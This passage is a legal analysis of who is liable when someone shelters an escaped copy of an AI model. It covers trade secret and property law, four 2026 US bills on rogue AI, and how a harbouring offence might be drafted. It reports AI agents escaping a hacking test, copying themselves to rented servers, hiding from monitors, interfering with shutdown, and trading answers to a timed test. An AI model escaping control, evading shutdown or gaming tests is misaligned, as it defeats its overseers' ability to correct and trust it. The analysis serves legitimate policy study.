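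Her best defence is that she lacks the two further intentions that section 1832 requires. The first is to convert the secret to the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner. She takes no payment. The copy may benefit from having a server, but "anyone" in a statute ordinarily means a person, and a thing cannot own money. The cloud provider does earn rent, but it would earn the same from any other customer, and she does not intend to enrich it. She would be in more legal danger if the copy started selling its work to pay for the server, because its earnings would relieve her of a monthly bill and a prosecutor could call that an economic benefit from the secret.

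She must also intend or know that the offence will injure the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes this as knowing that the misappropriation will injure the owner to the benefit of someone else. The developer still has its weights and its customers. It can argue that a competitor might take the weights from any extra server that holds them, but knowing of a risk is different from knowing that an injury will follow. If the copy serves no customers and stays where it is, a jury could reasonably doubt that she knew the developer would be injured.

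In the example, she is therefore probably not guilty under section 1832, though this is a closer question than any under the law on accomplices. A helper who rented out the copy's services would very likely be guilty. A helper who passed the weights to a foreign government might be guilty of a separate offence under section 1831, which carries up to 15 years in prison and does not require her to intend any economic benefit or any injury to the owner.

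The developer would have a better chance in civil court. Federal law lets the owner of a trade secret sue for misappropriation, which can include using a secret while knowing that someone acquired it by accident or mistake. The woman also could not defend her silence by saying that the weights were confidential, because the statute protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

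### Openly released weights

If the developer has published the weights, almost none of this applies. The weights are not secret, so section 1832 does not apply, and anyone who downloads them has the developer's permission. A licence may restrict how people use the model, but breaking it normally exposes the user to a civil claim and does not turn their copy into stolen goods. The woman would commit no property offence by renting a server for an open model, letting it run unsupervised and telling nobody.

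If an escaped copy of a closed model posted its own weights publicly, they would soon be too widely known to be secret, like those of an open model, and people who obtained them later would be hard to convict. Trade secret law depends on how well the developer has kept its secret, not on how dangerous the model is. Prosecutors could therefore use it in some cases against someone who helped a harmless closed model, but not against someone who helped a dangerous open one.

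### When the owner dies or disappears

An ownerless system is a running AI system that has no owner or operator, or none that can be found. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server, keeps running after its owner dies, and harms someone years later. They argue that a search for the responsible person would fail, and suggest that courts could instead proceed against the agent itself, as they do when they arrest ships.

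The owner's death alone would not make the agent legally ownerless. The owner's property would pass to their heirs, or to the state if they had none. That includes their rights in the agent and the money it has earned, which never belonged to the agent. An executor who found the agent could sell it or shut it down. But the executor might not know that it exists, and the only key to its wallet might be on the server with it.

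On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), who founded the AI Rights Institute, observes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He describes a more difficult case, a hypothetical agent called Lucy that has copied itself to a rented server and set up a wallet that only it controls. Lopez concedes that nobody has yet documented such a system. Lucy might have started in a company's laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, and the company or the teenager would have a good claim to own it, but anyone Lucy harmed would first have to find out which it was.

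Identifying the owner should be easier with a closed model. A developer that obtains the file can compare it with its own weights and recognise a match, so an escaped copy has an identifiable owner even if nobody knows where it is running. Identifying the owner is hard when an anonymous person built the agent on open weights, which anyone could have downloaded, and funded it with cryptocurrency.

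Owners can abandon most movable property, but courts generally look for evidence that they meant to. A developer that is searching for an escaped copy of its agent has not abandoned it. Someone who sets an agent running and publicly renounces it has a stronger claim to have abandoned it, but would still be liable for any carelessness in releasing it. Software can also be impossible for anyone to own from the start. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction certain unalterable programs as property, because nobody could own them.

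### Calves, elk and the first taker

Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of who should own escaped and ownerless AI systems. It starts from the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that when one AI agent creates another without human instructions, nobody owns the second. Fagan thinks this would be a mistake, partly because ownerless agents would pay no tax. An ownerless agent that prepared tax returns, for example, could undercut competitors that paid tax, which would give people a reason to build agents and disown them.

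Fagan would apply accession to agents that somebody can trace. This rule gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with, so the owner of a cow owns its calf. In his example, a company builds an agent to look for gaps between patents. The agent secretly makes a second agent, which uses the first one's discoveries to sell medical software. Fagan would give the second agent and its profits to the company, because a company that expected to lose them would invest less in the first agent. He admits that the analogy is loose, since a calf needs its mother while an autonomous agent can operate far from its maker.

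If nobody can trace the agent, Fagan would often give it to the first person who takes control of it, as the law gives a wild elk to the hunter who captures it. But landowners often get the bees and beavers that live on their land, and Fagan argues that a firm should likewise own an untraceable agent that it finds on its private server. A large cloud provider should not own an agent found on its servers, because it did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to put it to good use. The first person to gain decrypted access should own it instead. If the agent isn't worth the trouble of catching, a government or charity could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no point in declaring the government the owner of all such agents, since it wouldn't control them until somebody caught them.

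An escaped wild animal also becomes ownerless again if it stays free long enough. In 1898 a New York court applied this rule against a man who had lost a sea lion. Fagan thinks courts would probably treat an AI system the same way if it were hard to trace and slow to recover. If they did, the woman could eventually claim ownership of the copy, at least if the developer couldn't find it.

The rule works better for sea lions than for software, because someone who takes control of one running copy may leave a hundred others running elsewhere. Capturing a copy of a closed model would not end the developer's trade secret either, so the captor would own something he had no right to use. He might also commit a crime by breaking into someone else's cloud account to get it. Fagan recognises this last problem and says that legislators could change the hacking laws. Doing so for the sake of clear ownership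 would be a considerable risk, because anyone who broke into an account could claim to have been hunting an ownerless agent.

Fagan's argument about incentives is also already out of date. He says that giving lost agents to their finders would not discourage developers, because developers do not expect to lose any. In his example, an AI system costs 91 to build and would be worth 100. It is worth building if the developer ignores the chance of losing it, but not if the developer puts that chance at 10 per cent, which reduces the expected value to 90. After the incidents of 2026, developers can no longer assume that the chance is close to zero.

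### The keeper's liability

The liability rules in animal law are the more useful part for victims of a stray system. The English Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous kind of animal liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not careless. Anyone who owns or possesses the animal is its keeper, and someone who gives it up remains its keeper until another person becomes one. Taking in a stray only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not make a person its keeper.

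The Act does not apply to software, but a legislature could borrow its structure. The developer of an escaped copy would be liable as its owner, and the woman as its possessor. A man who renounced his agent would stay liable for it until somebody else took it over, so he would gain little by disowning it. A person who held a copy only to hand it back would not be liable. The rule would still not help a victim who could not identify the last keeper.

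One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the Hugging Face breach, objected that liability for animals is generally civil. An owner must pay if his animals damage a neighbour's property, but he is not treated as though he had trespassed there himself. This is right as a general rule, and it is a good reason not to turn a keeper's duty to pay into a crime. The Californian whose dogs killed her neighbour was guilty of murder because she knew she was endangering life, not merely because she owned the dogs. Another commenter replied that an AI system is a machine, and that the law does not hold owners strictly liable whenever a machine malfunctions. But few machines can leave their owner's premises and set themselves up elsewhere, and this ability makes the comparison with animals worth considering.

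### Who can stop it

A cloud provider can usually stop an AI system running on its machines, even if nobody owns the system, by suspending the account under its terms of service. This may be the only practical remedy for an ownerless system, and nobody with a right to the account is likely to complain. But the provider has to notice the system first, and Fagan points out that a malicious agent could imitate ordinary users and behave harmlessly whenever it was likely to be discovered. If the agent also paid its bills on time, the provider would have little reason to investigate.

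The developer of a closed model can ask a court to order the woman to stop using the weights and delete them. If a jury convicted her under section 1832, the court could also order forfeiture or destruction. Neither order would affect copies that other people hold. A dead owner's executor could cancel the server if he could prove to the provider that the account belonged to the owner.

A victim can seek compensation from the developer or operator, if one can be found, or from the dead owner's estate, up to the value of what he left. The woman is another obvious defendant because the account is in her name. The provider has more money, but it will say that it rented out a server like any other. Fagan suggests that a host that knowingly facilitates hacking by an AI system could be liable for aiding and abetting, but this is doubtful under the present law on accomplices.

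## What the bills of 2026 would punish

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed four bills about AI systems that act beyond their makers' control. None appears to have become law by December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced. MeriTalk reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, which makes quick passage unlikely.

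The bills are mostly about companies, but two of the four could also punish the woman with the server. One might treat her as a hacker once the copy had done some damage, and the other could in some circumstances send her to prison for up to 20 years.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require the companies behind the largest AI systems to be able to turn them off, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

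The bill binds a "covered entity", meaning a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing. A company that built a model purely for its own use would not be covered, and anyone who runs a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt, however much the system cost. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so the treatment of open models could change.

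A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
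- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.
- There is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.

If the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, he could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, so the government would have no switch of its own. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if he did not decide within five days. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

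A company that receives an order under this bill must preserve the system's weights and operating records, so a shutdown does not destroy the system.

The penalties are civil and do not include prison. They run up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. The department would not have to prove that the company meant to break the rules, although culpability and good-faith efforts would affect the amount.

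The woman with the server is not a covered entity, since she offers the copy to nobody and earns nothing from it, but she could still help to trigger an order. The bill limits the concealment trigger to concealment by the system itself, but puts no such limit on interference with a shutdown instruction. If the developer lawfully instructed the copy to shut down and she blocked the instruction, that would seem to be a covered incident. The order would then go to the developer, which does not control her server and might be unable to comply. The bill has no express defence for a developer that cannot comply, and the developer's efforts would count only in setting the fine.

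Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a larger gap. The bill counts an incident only if it occurs outside red-teaming (staged attacks meant to find a system's flaws) "or other structured testing". In the breach that the sponsors cite, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and the main model involved was unreleased. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment in which red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the Secretary's power to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents, so the bill would probably not cover that breach.

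The bill's sponsors argue in a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that some AI systems can cause catastrophic harm and that their developers should be able to slow or stop them. A shutdown can also do harm, for instance to a hospital that has come to depend on the model, so the bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The Secretary may also require companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version.

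In late November the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends. If that fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will take control of the chamber in January.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much more drastic bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The ban would apply to any "person or entity", with no threshold for revenue or computing power.

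The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed during September. Their early summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The statement they issued on introducing the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters in a criminal law because the early wording would arguably have covered products already on sale.

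Anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business.

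The sponsors' summary does not specify what a defendant must have known or intended. American courts usually require some guilty knowledge for a serious crime even when Congress leaves it out, and a criminal attempt normally requires intent. A person who honestly mistook a superintelligent system for an ordinary one should therefore have a defence.

The woman's liability depends largely on what the copy is and what she knows about it. If it is a superintelligence and she knows that, a prosecutor could argue that she deploys it by paying for the machine it runs on, and that she circumvents the ban by hiding it from the department that is supposed to supervise its destruction. Her lawyer would say that deploying a system means putting it to use, and that she doesn't use it for anything. The lawyer could add that "circumvent" is meant for companies that move a banned project to a subsidiary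 or a foreign data centre. Both readings are plausible, and a court that resolved doubts in the defendant's favour would choose hers.

If the copy is only an advanced model, the pause on development would not obviously affect her, because she develops nothing. But once the new rules were in place, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An escaped copy would not have approval, so the dispute over the word "deploy" would arise again.

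The bill would also make ordinary accomplice liability more useful. At present, someone who helps a dangerous AI system usually cannot be an accomplice, because there is no human offender. If building a superintelligence were a crime, a person who knowingly rented a data centre to the builders to help them would be as guilty as they were. A person who helped only the finished system, after its makers had lost control of it, would still not be anyone's accomplice.

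The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the Kill Switch Act, which would require a company to preserve the weights. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which duty came first. Investigators would probably want the weights kept at least until they understood what had gone wrong.

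Sanders's office argues that the companies promised to pause if their technology became hard to control, but have taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Some of their employees agree with Sanders about the danger. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, at a time when Washington is also worried about Chinese competition. To address that competition, the sponsors propose seeking international agreements and using export controls. That is the right kind of answer, but it depends on other governments, and a pause in America would begin before they had agreed to anything.

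### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October. It had not passed when the law firm Dickinson Wright published *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) on 9 November. It is the bill most directly aimed at the summer's breaches. The present hacking law makes such breaches harder to prosecute when no human intended them, and the bill tries to solve that problem.

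According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

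The two mental elements differ. A developer who merely "had reason to know" has been careless, which is a low standard for a crime that carries prison. The operator's standard is higher but harder to interpret. Taken literally, it requires the agent to be reckless, and the law has so far looked for that state of mind only in persons. Hawley's own description makes more sense. In a Washington Post article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the statute requires the operator to be reckless, prosecutors could prove it with ordinary evidence, such as warnings the operator had read and ignored.

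On that reading, the bill could well apply to the woman. If she went on paying after reading about the copy's first intrusion, and the copy then broke into another company and did damage, she would have knowingly kept a hacking agent running despite an obvious risk. Her lack of intent protects her under present law but might not under this bill.

Her best argument would be that she is not an operator. Dickinson Wright describes the operator as the business that turned the agent on, gave it credentials and "pointed it at a task". She gave the copy a login but no task. Hawley's version is worse for her, because he would punish users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes, and she is allowing the copy to act. But she commits no offence under either description until the copy damages something. Modal's customer would also be safe, because he did not know that an agent was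 on his machine.

If the bill applied to the July breach, prosecutors would have a much better case than they have now. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. The trial would be about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

Hawley mainly argues that AI agents are products. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that every company that makes a faulty product has to pay for the harm it causes (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He also predicts that developers who expect to be liable will take more care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a related point when he called the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge unenforceable because companies could stop being morally bound. The comparison with products supports only the civil half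 of the bill, since makers of defective products normally pay damages and do not go to prison. The criminal half needs a separate argument.

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, argues against the bill by comparing it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The objection is fair when a human criminal directs the agent, as in the site's example of Chinese hackers who impersonate American officials. It fails for the July incident, in which no human was directing the agent. RedState also fears that the bill would have a chilling effect on American companies while they compete with China, and Republican senators at the hearing shared the worry about falling behind. A rule based on reasonable safeguards should burden a careful developer less than strict liability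 would. But no court has yet said what reasonable safeguards against an agent like OpenAI's would be, and the first companies to find out would do so by being sued.

Operators can also take on liability through their contracts. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which company pays a civil judgment, but it cannot transfer a criminal conviction. A small firm that bought an agent and ignored its warnings might have to pay the judgment and also be convicted.

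### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced this bill on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write them and that they would be voluntary for most organisations. Despite its name, the bill would not make it a crime to run or help a rogue AI system.

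According to a release from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of the agents on a network, verify who built and who operates each one, watch for agents that exceed their limits, and revoke their access. Gottheimer's reason is that most organisations cannot tell which agents are running in their systems or who is behind them. That was certainly true of Modal's customer and, to some extent, of OpenAI.

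The bill could affect the woman indirectly. If her cloud provider adopted the standards, it might discover the copy and ask her who had built it. She would then have to tell the truth, lie or close the account. But identity checks work best on agents whose operators want them to be recognised. An escaped copy using her account would be under a real customer's name, so the provider might not investigate further.

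The supporters listed in Gottheimer's release include GoDaddy and Infoblox, whose businesses depend on the internet's domain name system. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting standards built on that system. The companies have an obvious commercial interest in this, but they could still be right about the need to know which agents are on a network. The bill's weakness is that it sets out how organisations should look for agents but doesn't require them to look, except in federal procurement.

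### British proposals

In Britain the closest proposals are the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and a proposed shutdown power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government introduced the second bill in November 2025 to extend the country's cybersecurity rules to more organisations, including data centres. Those rules regulate the organisations that run infrastructure, not their customers. A shutdown power modelled on them would target whoever houses the server, so the authorities could take the copy offline without accusing the woman of anything. To punish her, Parliament would have to make it an offence for a private person to obstruct a shutdown order. Like Sanders and Casar's ban, a British ban on superintelligence would raise the question of whether someone who keeps a system running has deployed it.

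### Developers, operators and helpers

The American bills differ most in whom they bind and what a prosecutor or regulator would have to prove.

| Bill | Whom it binds | What it would punish | Mental element | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies with large commercial AI systems | Having no means of shutdown, failing to report, defying an order | None | $20 million a day (civil) |
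| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone | Developing or deploying superintelligence, breaking or circumventing the pause | None named in the sponsors' summary | 20 years in prison, or dissolution for a company |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Running an agent that does hacking damage, or building one without reasonable safeguards | Knowledge and recklessness for operators, "reason to know" for developers | Prison |
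| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mainly federal agencies and contractors | Nothing | None | None |

All of the bills deal with developers in some way. Going by their texts or their sponsors' descriptions, none makes it an offence in itself to shelter or assist an AI system. A helper would be liable only if a court could treat her as an operator under Hawley and Murphy's bill, or as someone who deploys or circumvents under Sanders and Casar's. If the copy is harmless and falls short of what Sanders and Casar would regulate, the woman could hide it for years without breaking any of these rules.

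Hawley and Murphy's bill would, oddly, distinguish between people with the same knowledge and motive according to whether they supplied the computer. Suppose a man lends the copy his telephone number and bank card so that it can open accounts, knowing that it has already hacked one company. He contributes at least as much to the next break-in as the woman does. But he runs nothing, so it would be hard to call him an operator, and he hasn't deployed anything either. The same is true of a courier who carries the weights across a border on a drive, unless property law applies to him.

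States might act before Congress does. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop them from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, but those duties concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A state law against sheltering an escaped copy of an AI system would not deal with any of these, and it would apply to people who are not developers.

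## How an offence of helping or sheltering an AI system could be written

No state appears to have passed or introduced a law against sheltering an AI system, and no scholar seems to have proposed one. Lawyers discuss runaway systems mostly to work out who should pay for the damage. For example, a notice from the University of Copenhagen (2026) about the Center for AI Safety's newsletter raises the question of liability for agents that stay active on various hosts, but not whether knowingly hosting one is a crime.

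The closest proposals would punish different people or different acts. *From Slaves to Synths?* lists several options for legislators, including a ban on creating self-aware or self-replicating machines, which the law would treat as contraband. The option as described covers only makers, but legislatures that ban contraband usually ban possessing it too, so they could easily extend such a statute to helpers. In Michigan, Representative Lightner's bill HB 4667 would make it a felony to develop, possess or use an AI system with intent to commit a crime, according to *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing*. The bill would cover someone who keeps an escaped copy of an AI system so that it can hack, but not someone who only wants the copy to survive.

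Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to make companies criminally liable if their AI products "aid or abet" crime, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*. His proposal concerns AI systems that help humans commit crimes. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for off-switches, a ban on AI personhood and criminal penalties for some executives, but does not mention private parties who help AI systems.

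A legislature that wanted to create this offence would have to build it from older ones. American law already punishes people who shelter fugitives or migrants, or who support terrorist organisations, and the differences between these statutes matter a great deal for someone who rents a server for an AI system.

### Which systems it would cover

The term "autonomous AI system" is far too broad for this offence, because it covers thousands of office agents that do what their owners bought them to do. A drafter would want to single out dangerous systems, and could borrow from existing texts. California's statute on frontier models, which CounselStack reproduces, counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Such a risk means one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An amendment filed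 with the House Rules Committee refers to "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity" involving AI, and to systems that improve themselves in a way that creates a reasonable risk of listed harms.

These definitions suit developers, who employ people to measure such risks, but would work poorly for a private helper. The woman knows that her copy has escaped, but she has no way to find out whether it could contribute to 50 deaths. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow.

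A simpler definition, which people could apply, would cover any system that runs without the permission of somebody entitled to run it. But it would miss an ownerless system that an anonymous person built on open weights, because the licence lets anyone run the model. A drafter can avoid most of these difficulties by having an official name the specific system, much as a warrant names a fugitive.

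### An order, a list or mere knowledge

The federal offence of harbouring a fugitive, section 1071 of title 18, applies only once federal officers have a warrant for the fugitive's arrest. It covers anyone who "harbors or conceals" the fugitive "so as to prevent his discovery and arrest" and has "notice or knowledge" that the warrant exists.

For an AI system, a shutdown order could take the place of the warrant. Someone in authority would have reviewed the evidence, and the helper would know exactly when she had to stop. But no American official has a general power to issue such an order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, in consultation with the director of national intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, whether to issue one, but his orders would bind only the company. Under a bill that Anthropic is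 lobbying for, the Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt a model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A judge's review is a better safeguard, but this bill also deals with companies and their releases. A harbouring offence would need an order that names the running system and binds everyone who has notice of the order.

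The terrorism offence in section 2339B of title 18 punishes anyone who "knowingly provides material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation, and the Secretary of State decides which organisations are listed. A listed organisation has 30 days to challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. A person on trial for supporting it cannot challenge the listing. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI systems, the listed system would be most affected but could not challenge the decision, because a thing cannot bring a case. The developer might welcome the listing. Congress would therefore have to let somebody else contest it, perhaps anyone who hosts the system or depends on it.

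The offence of harbouring migrants requires no prior official decision about the particular person. Under section 1324 of title 8, it is a crime to conceal, harbour or shield someone from detection "knowing or in reckless disregard of the fact" that the person is in the country unlawfully. An equivalent for AI would apply as soon as a helper knew that a system had escaped, or ignored an obvious risk that it had. It would therefore cover the period before the authorities had heard of the escape, when help probably matters most. But each helper would have to judge the system's legal position herself, often relying on what the system told her.

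### What the helper would have to do

Harbouring is narrower than helping. In *United States v. Shapiro* (1940), a federal appeals court held that giving a fugitive money so that he could hide was not harbouring him. Someone who sent cryptocurrency to an escaped copy would have the same defence. The woman would have a weaker defence because she pays the cloud provider directly for the copy's shelter, which is more like booking a fugitive's hotel room than giving him money.

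Courts have also disagreed about what counts as harbouring a migrant. Deanna Costello collected her boyfriend from a bus station, knowing that he was in the country illegally, and he lived with her for about seven months. A federal appeals court reversed her conviction in 2012. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that harbouring means deliberately protecting someone from the authorities, and that Costello had just let her boyfriend live with her. The woman with the server could try a similar defence, because she rented it in her own name and hid nothing. The defence might fail, because she rented the server only to keep the copy running, whereas Costello's boyfriend lived with her for other reasons.

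"Material support" is much broader. The definition covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", and its examples include money, lodging, false identification, communications equipment and transport. It excludes only medicine and religious materials. The examples already include most of what an escaped copy needs. Computing power is not among them, but it is plainly a service.

The phrase would also cover many innocent transactions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes RentAHuman.ai, a website through which AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A student who photographed a shop front for an agent would have provided a service, and if the agent had escaped, her guilt would depend only on the mental element. A short closed list of prohibited acts would be safer. It could cover supplying computing power, money, accounts or identity documents, moving the hardware or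 the weights, and lying to officials about where the system is, but it should leave out mere silence.

### What the helper would have to know

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of supporting a terrorist organisation without intending to further terrorism. American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, and they argued that the offence should require an intention to further terrorism. The Court disagreed because Congress had chosen instead to require knowledge of the organisation's connection with terrorism.

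A similar rule would remove the woman's best defence under present law, that she does not want the copy to hack anybody. Knowing what she was supporting would be enough to make her guilty. The Court's reasons apply only partly to an AI system. It accepted that money is fungible, so a donation for peaceful work frees other funds for violence, and the same is true of computing power. It also thought that outside help makes a terrorist group look legitimate, but this is a minor concern when the help is a monthly payment to a cloud provider.

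A recklessness standard, like the one in section 1324, would cover a person who suspects that his customer is an escaped copy and chooses not to ask. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 goes further. Under that Act, a person who sends money commits an offence if he has "reasonable cause to suspect" that someone may use it for terrorism. The parents of Jack Letts, a young man who had gone to territory held by Islamic State, argued that the offence required actual suspicion. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that it was enough if the facts they knew gave reasonable cause for suspicion. A jury later convicted them over a payment of £223. If Parliament applied that standard to AI systems, a person could commit the crime without suspecting that she was dealing with one.

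A lenient statute can require that the defendant acted "willfully", which in American criminal law usually means knowing that the act is unlawful. S. 321, a bill in the U.S. Congress to cut AI ties with China, uses that word for committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a violation, but not for aiding and abetting one. A willfulness requirement would protect confused helpers, and also anyone who could persuade a jury that they had never heard of the law.

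### Speech

A ban on "support" can also cover speech. The activists in *Holder* wanted to give lessons and advice, and the Court held that Congress could forbid this if they did it in coordination with a listed foreign group. It stressed that people remained free to speak independently, including in the group's favour. It also said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations.

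An escaped copy of a Californian company's model is hard to describe as foreign, so *Holder* only weakly supports banning conversation with one. Other cases weigh against such a ban. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that obstructed the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad, because Americans had a right to receive it even if its senders had no rights of their own. A person who reads what an escaped copy writes could make the same argument, and the copy's lack of rights would not defeat it.

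The First Amendment would clearly protect an essay arguing that people should leave escaped systems alone, or a sermon on the duty to shelter them. Instructions for sheltering them are a harder case. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a man who had sold hundreds of migrants a worthless route to citizenship challenged a part of section 1324 that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" illegal residence. Read literally, those words would cover a grandmother who tells her grandson to stay. The Supreme Court upheld the provision by reading it to cover only intentional solicitation and facilitation of unlawful acts. A drafter who wrote "encourages" into an AI offence would be relying on judges to narrow it in the same way.

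A ban on uploading an escaped copy's weights would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but a ban on discussing how it escaped probably would not. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but still upheld an order against posting the software because of what it did when run. Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read source code to learn from it, while nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

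The free speech objection is strong against copying the terrorism statute word for word, because that statute's definition of material support includes training and "expert advice or assistance". The objection is much weaker against a statute that covers only computing power, money, accounts and transport.

### Exceptions for research, incident response and evidence

In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteer researchers have since found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Someone who studies these agents may want such a site to stay online for a few days. An owner who agrees is knowingly giving autonomous AI systems somewhere to communicate, and would need a defence if a material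 support rule applied.

The terrorism statute lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve certain kinds of support in advance. Permits would not help someone who finds an unfamiliar process on a company server and has no time to apply for one. That person may have to leave the process running while tracing its connections, since shutting it down could destroy evidence and alert other copies of the system.

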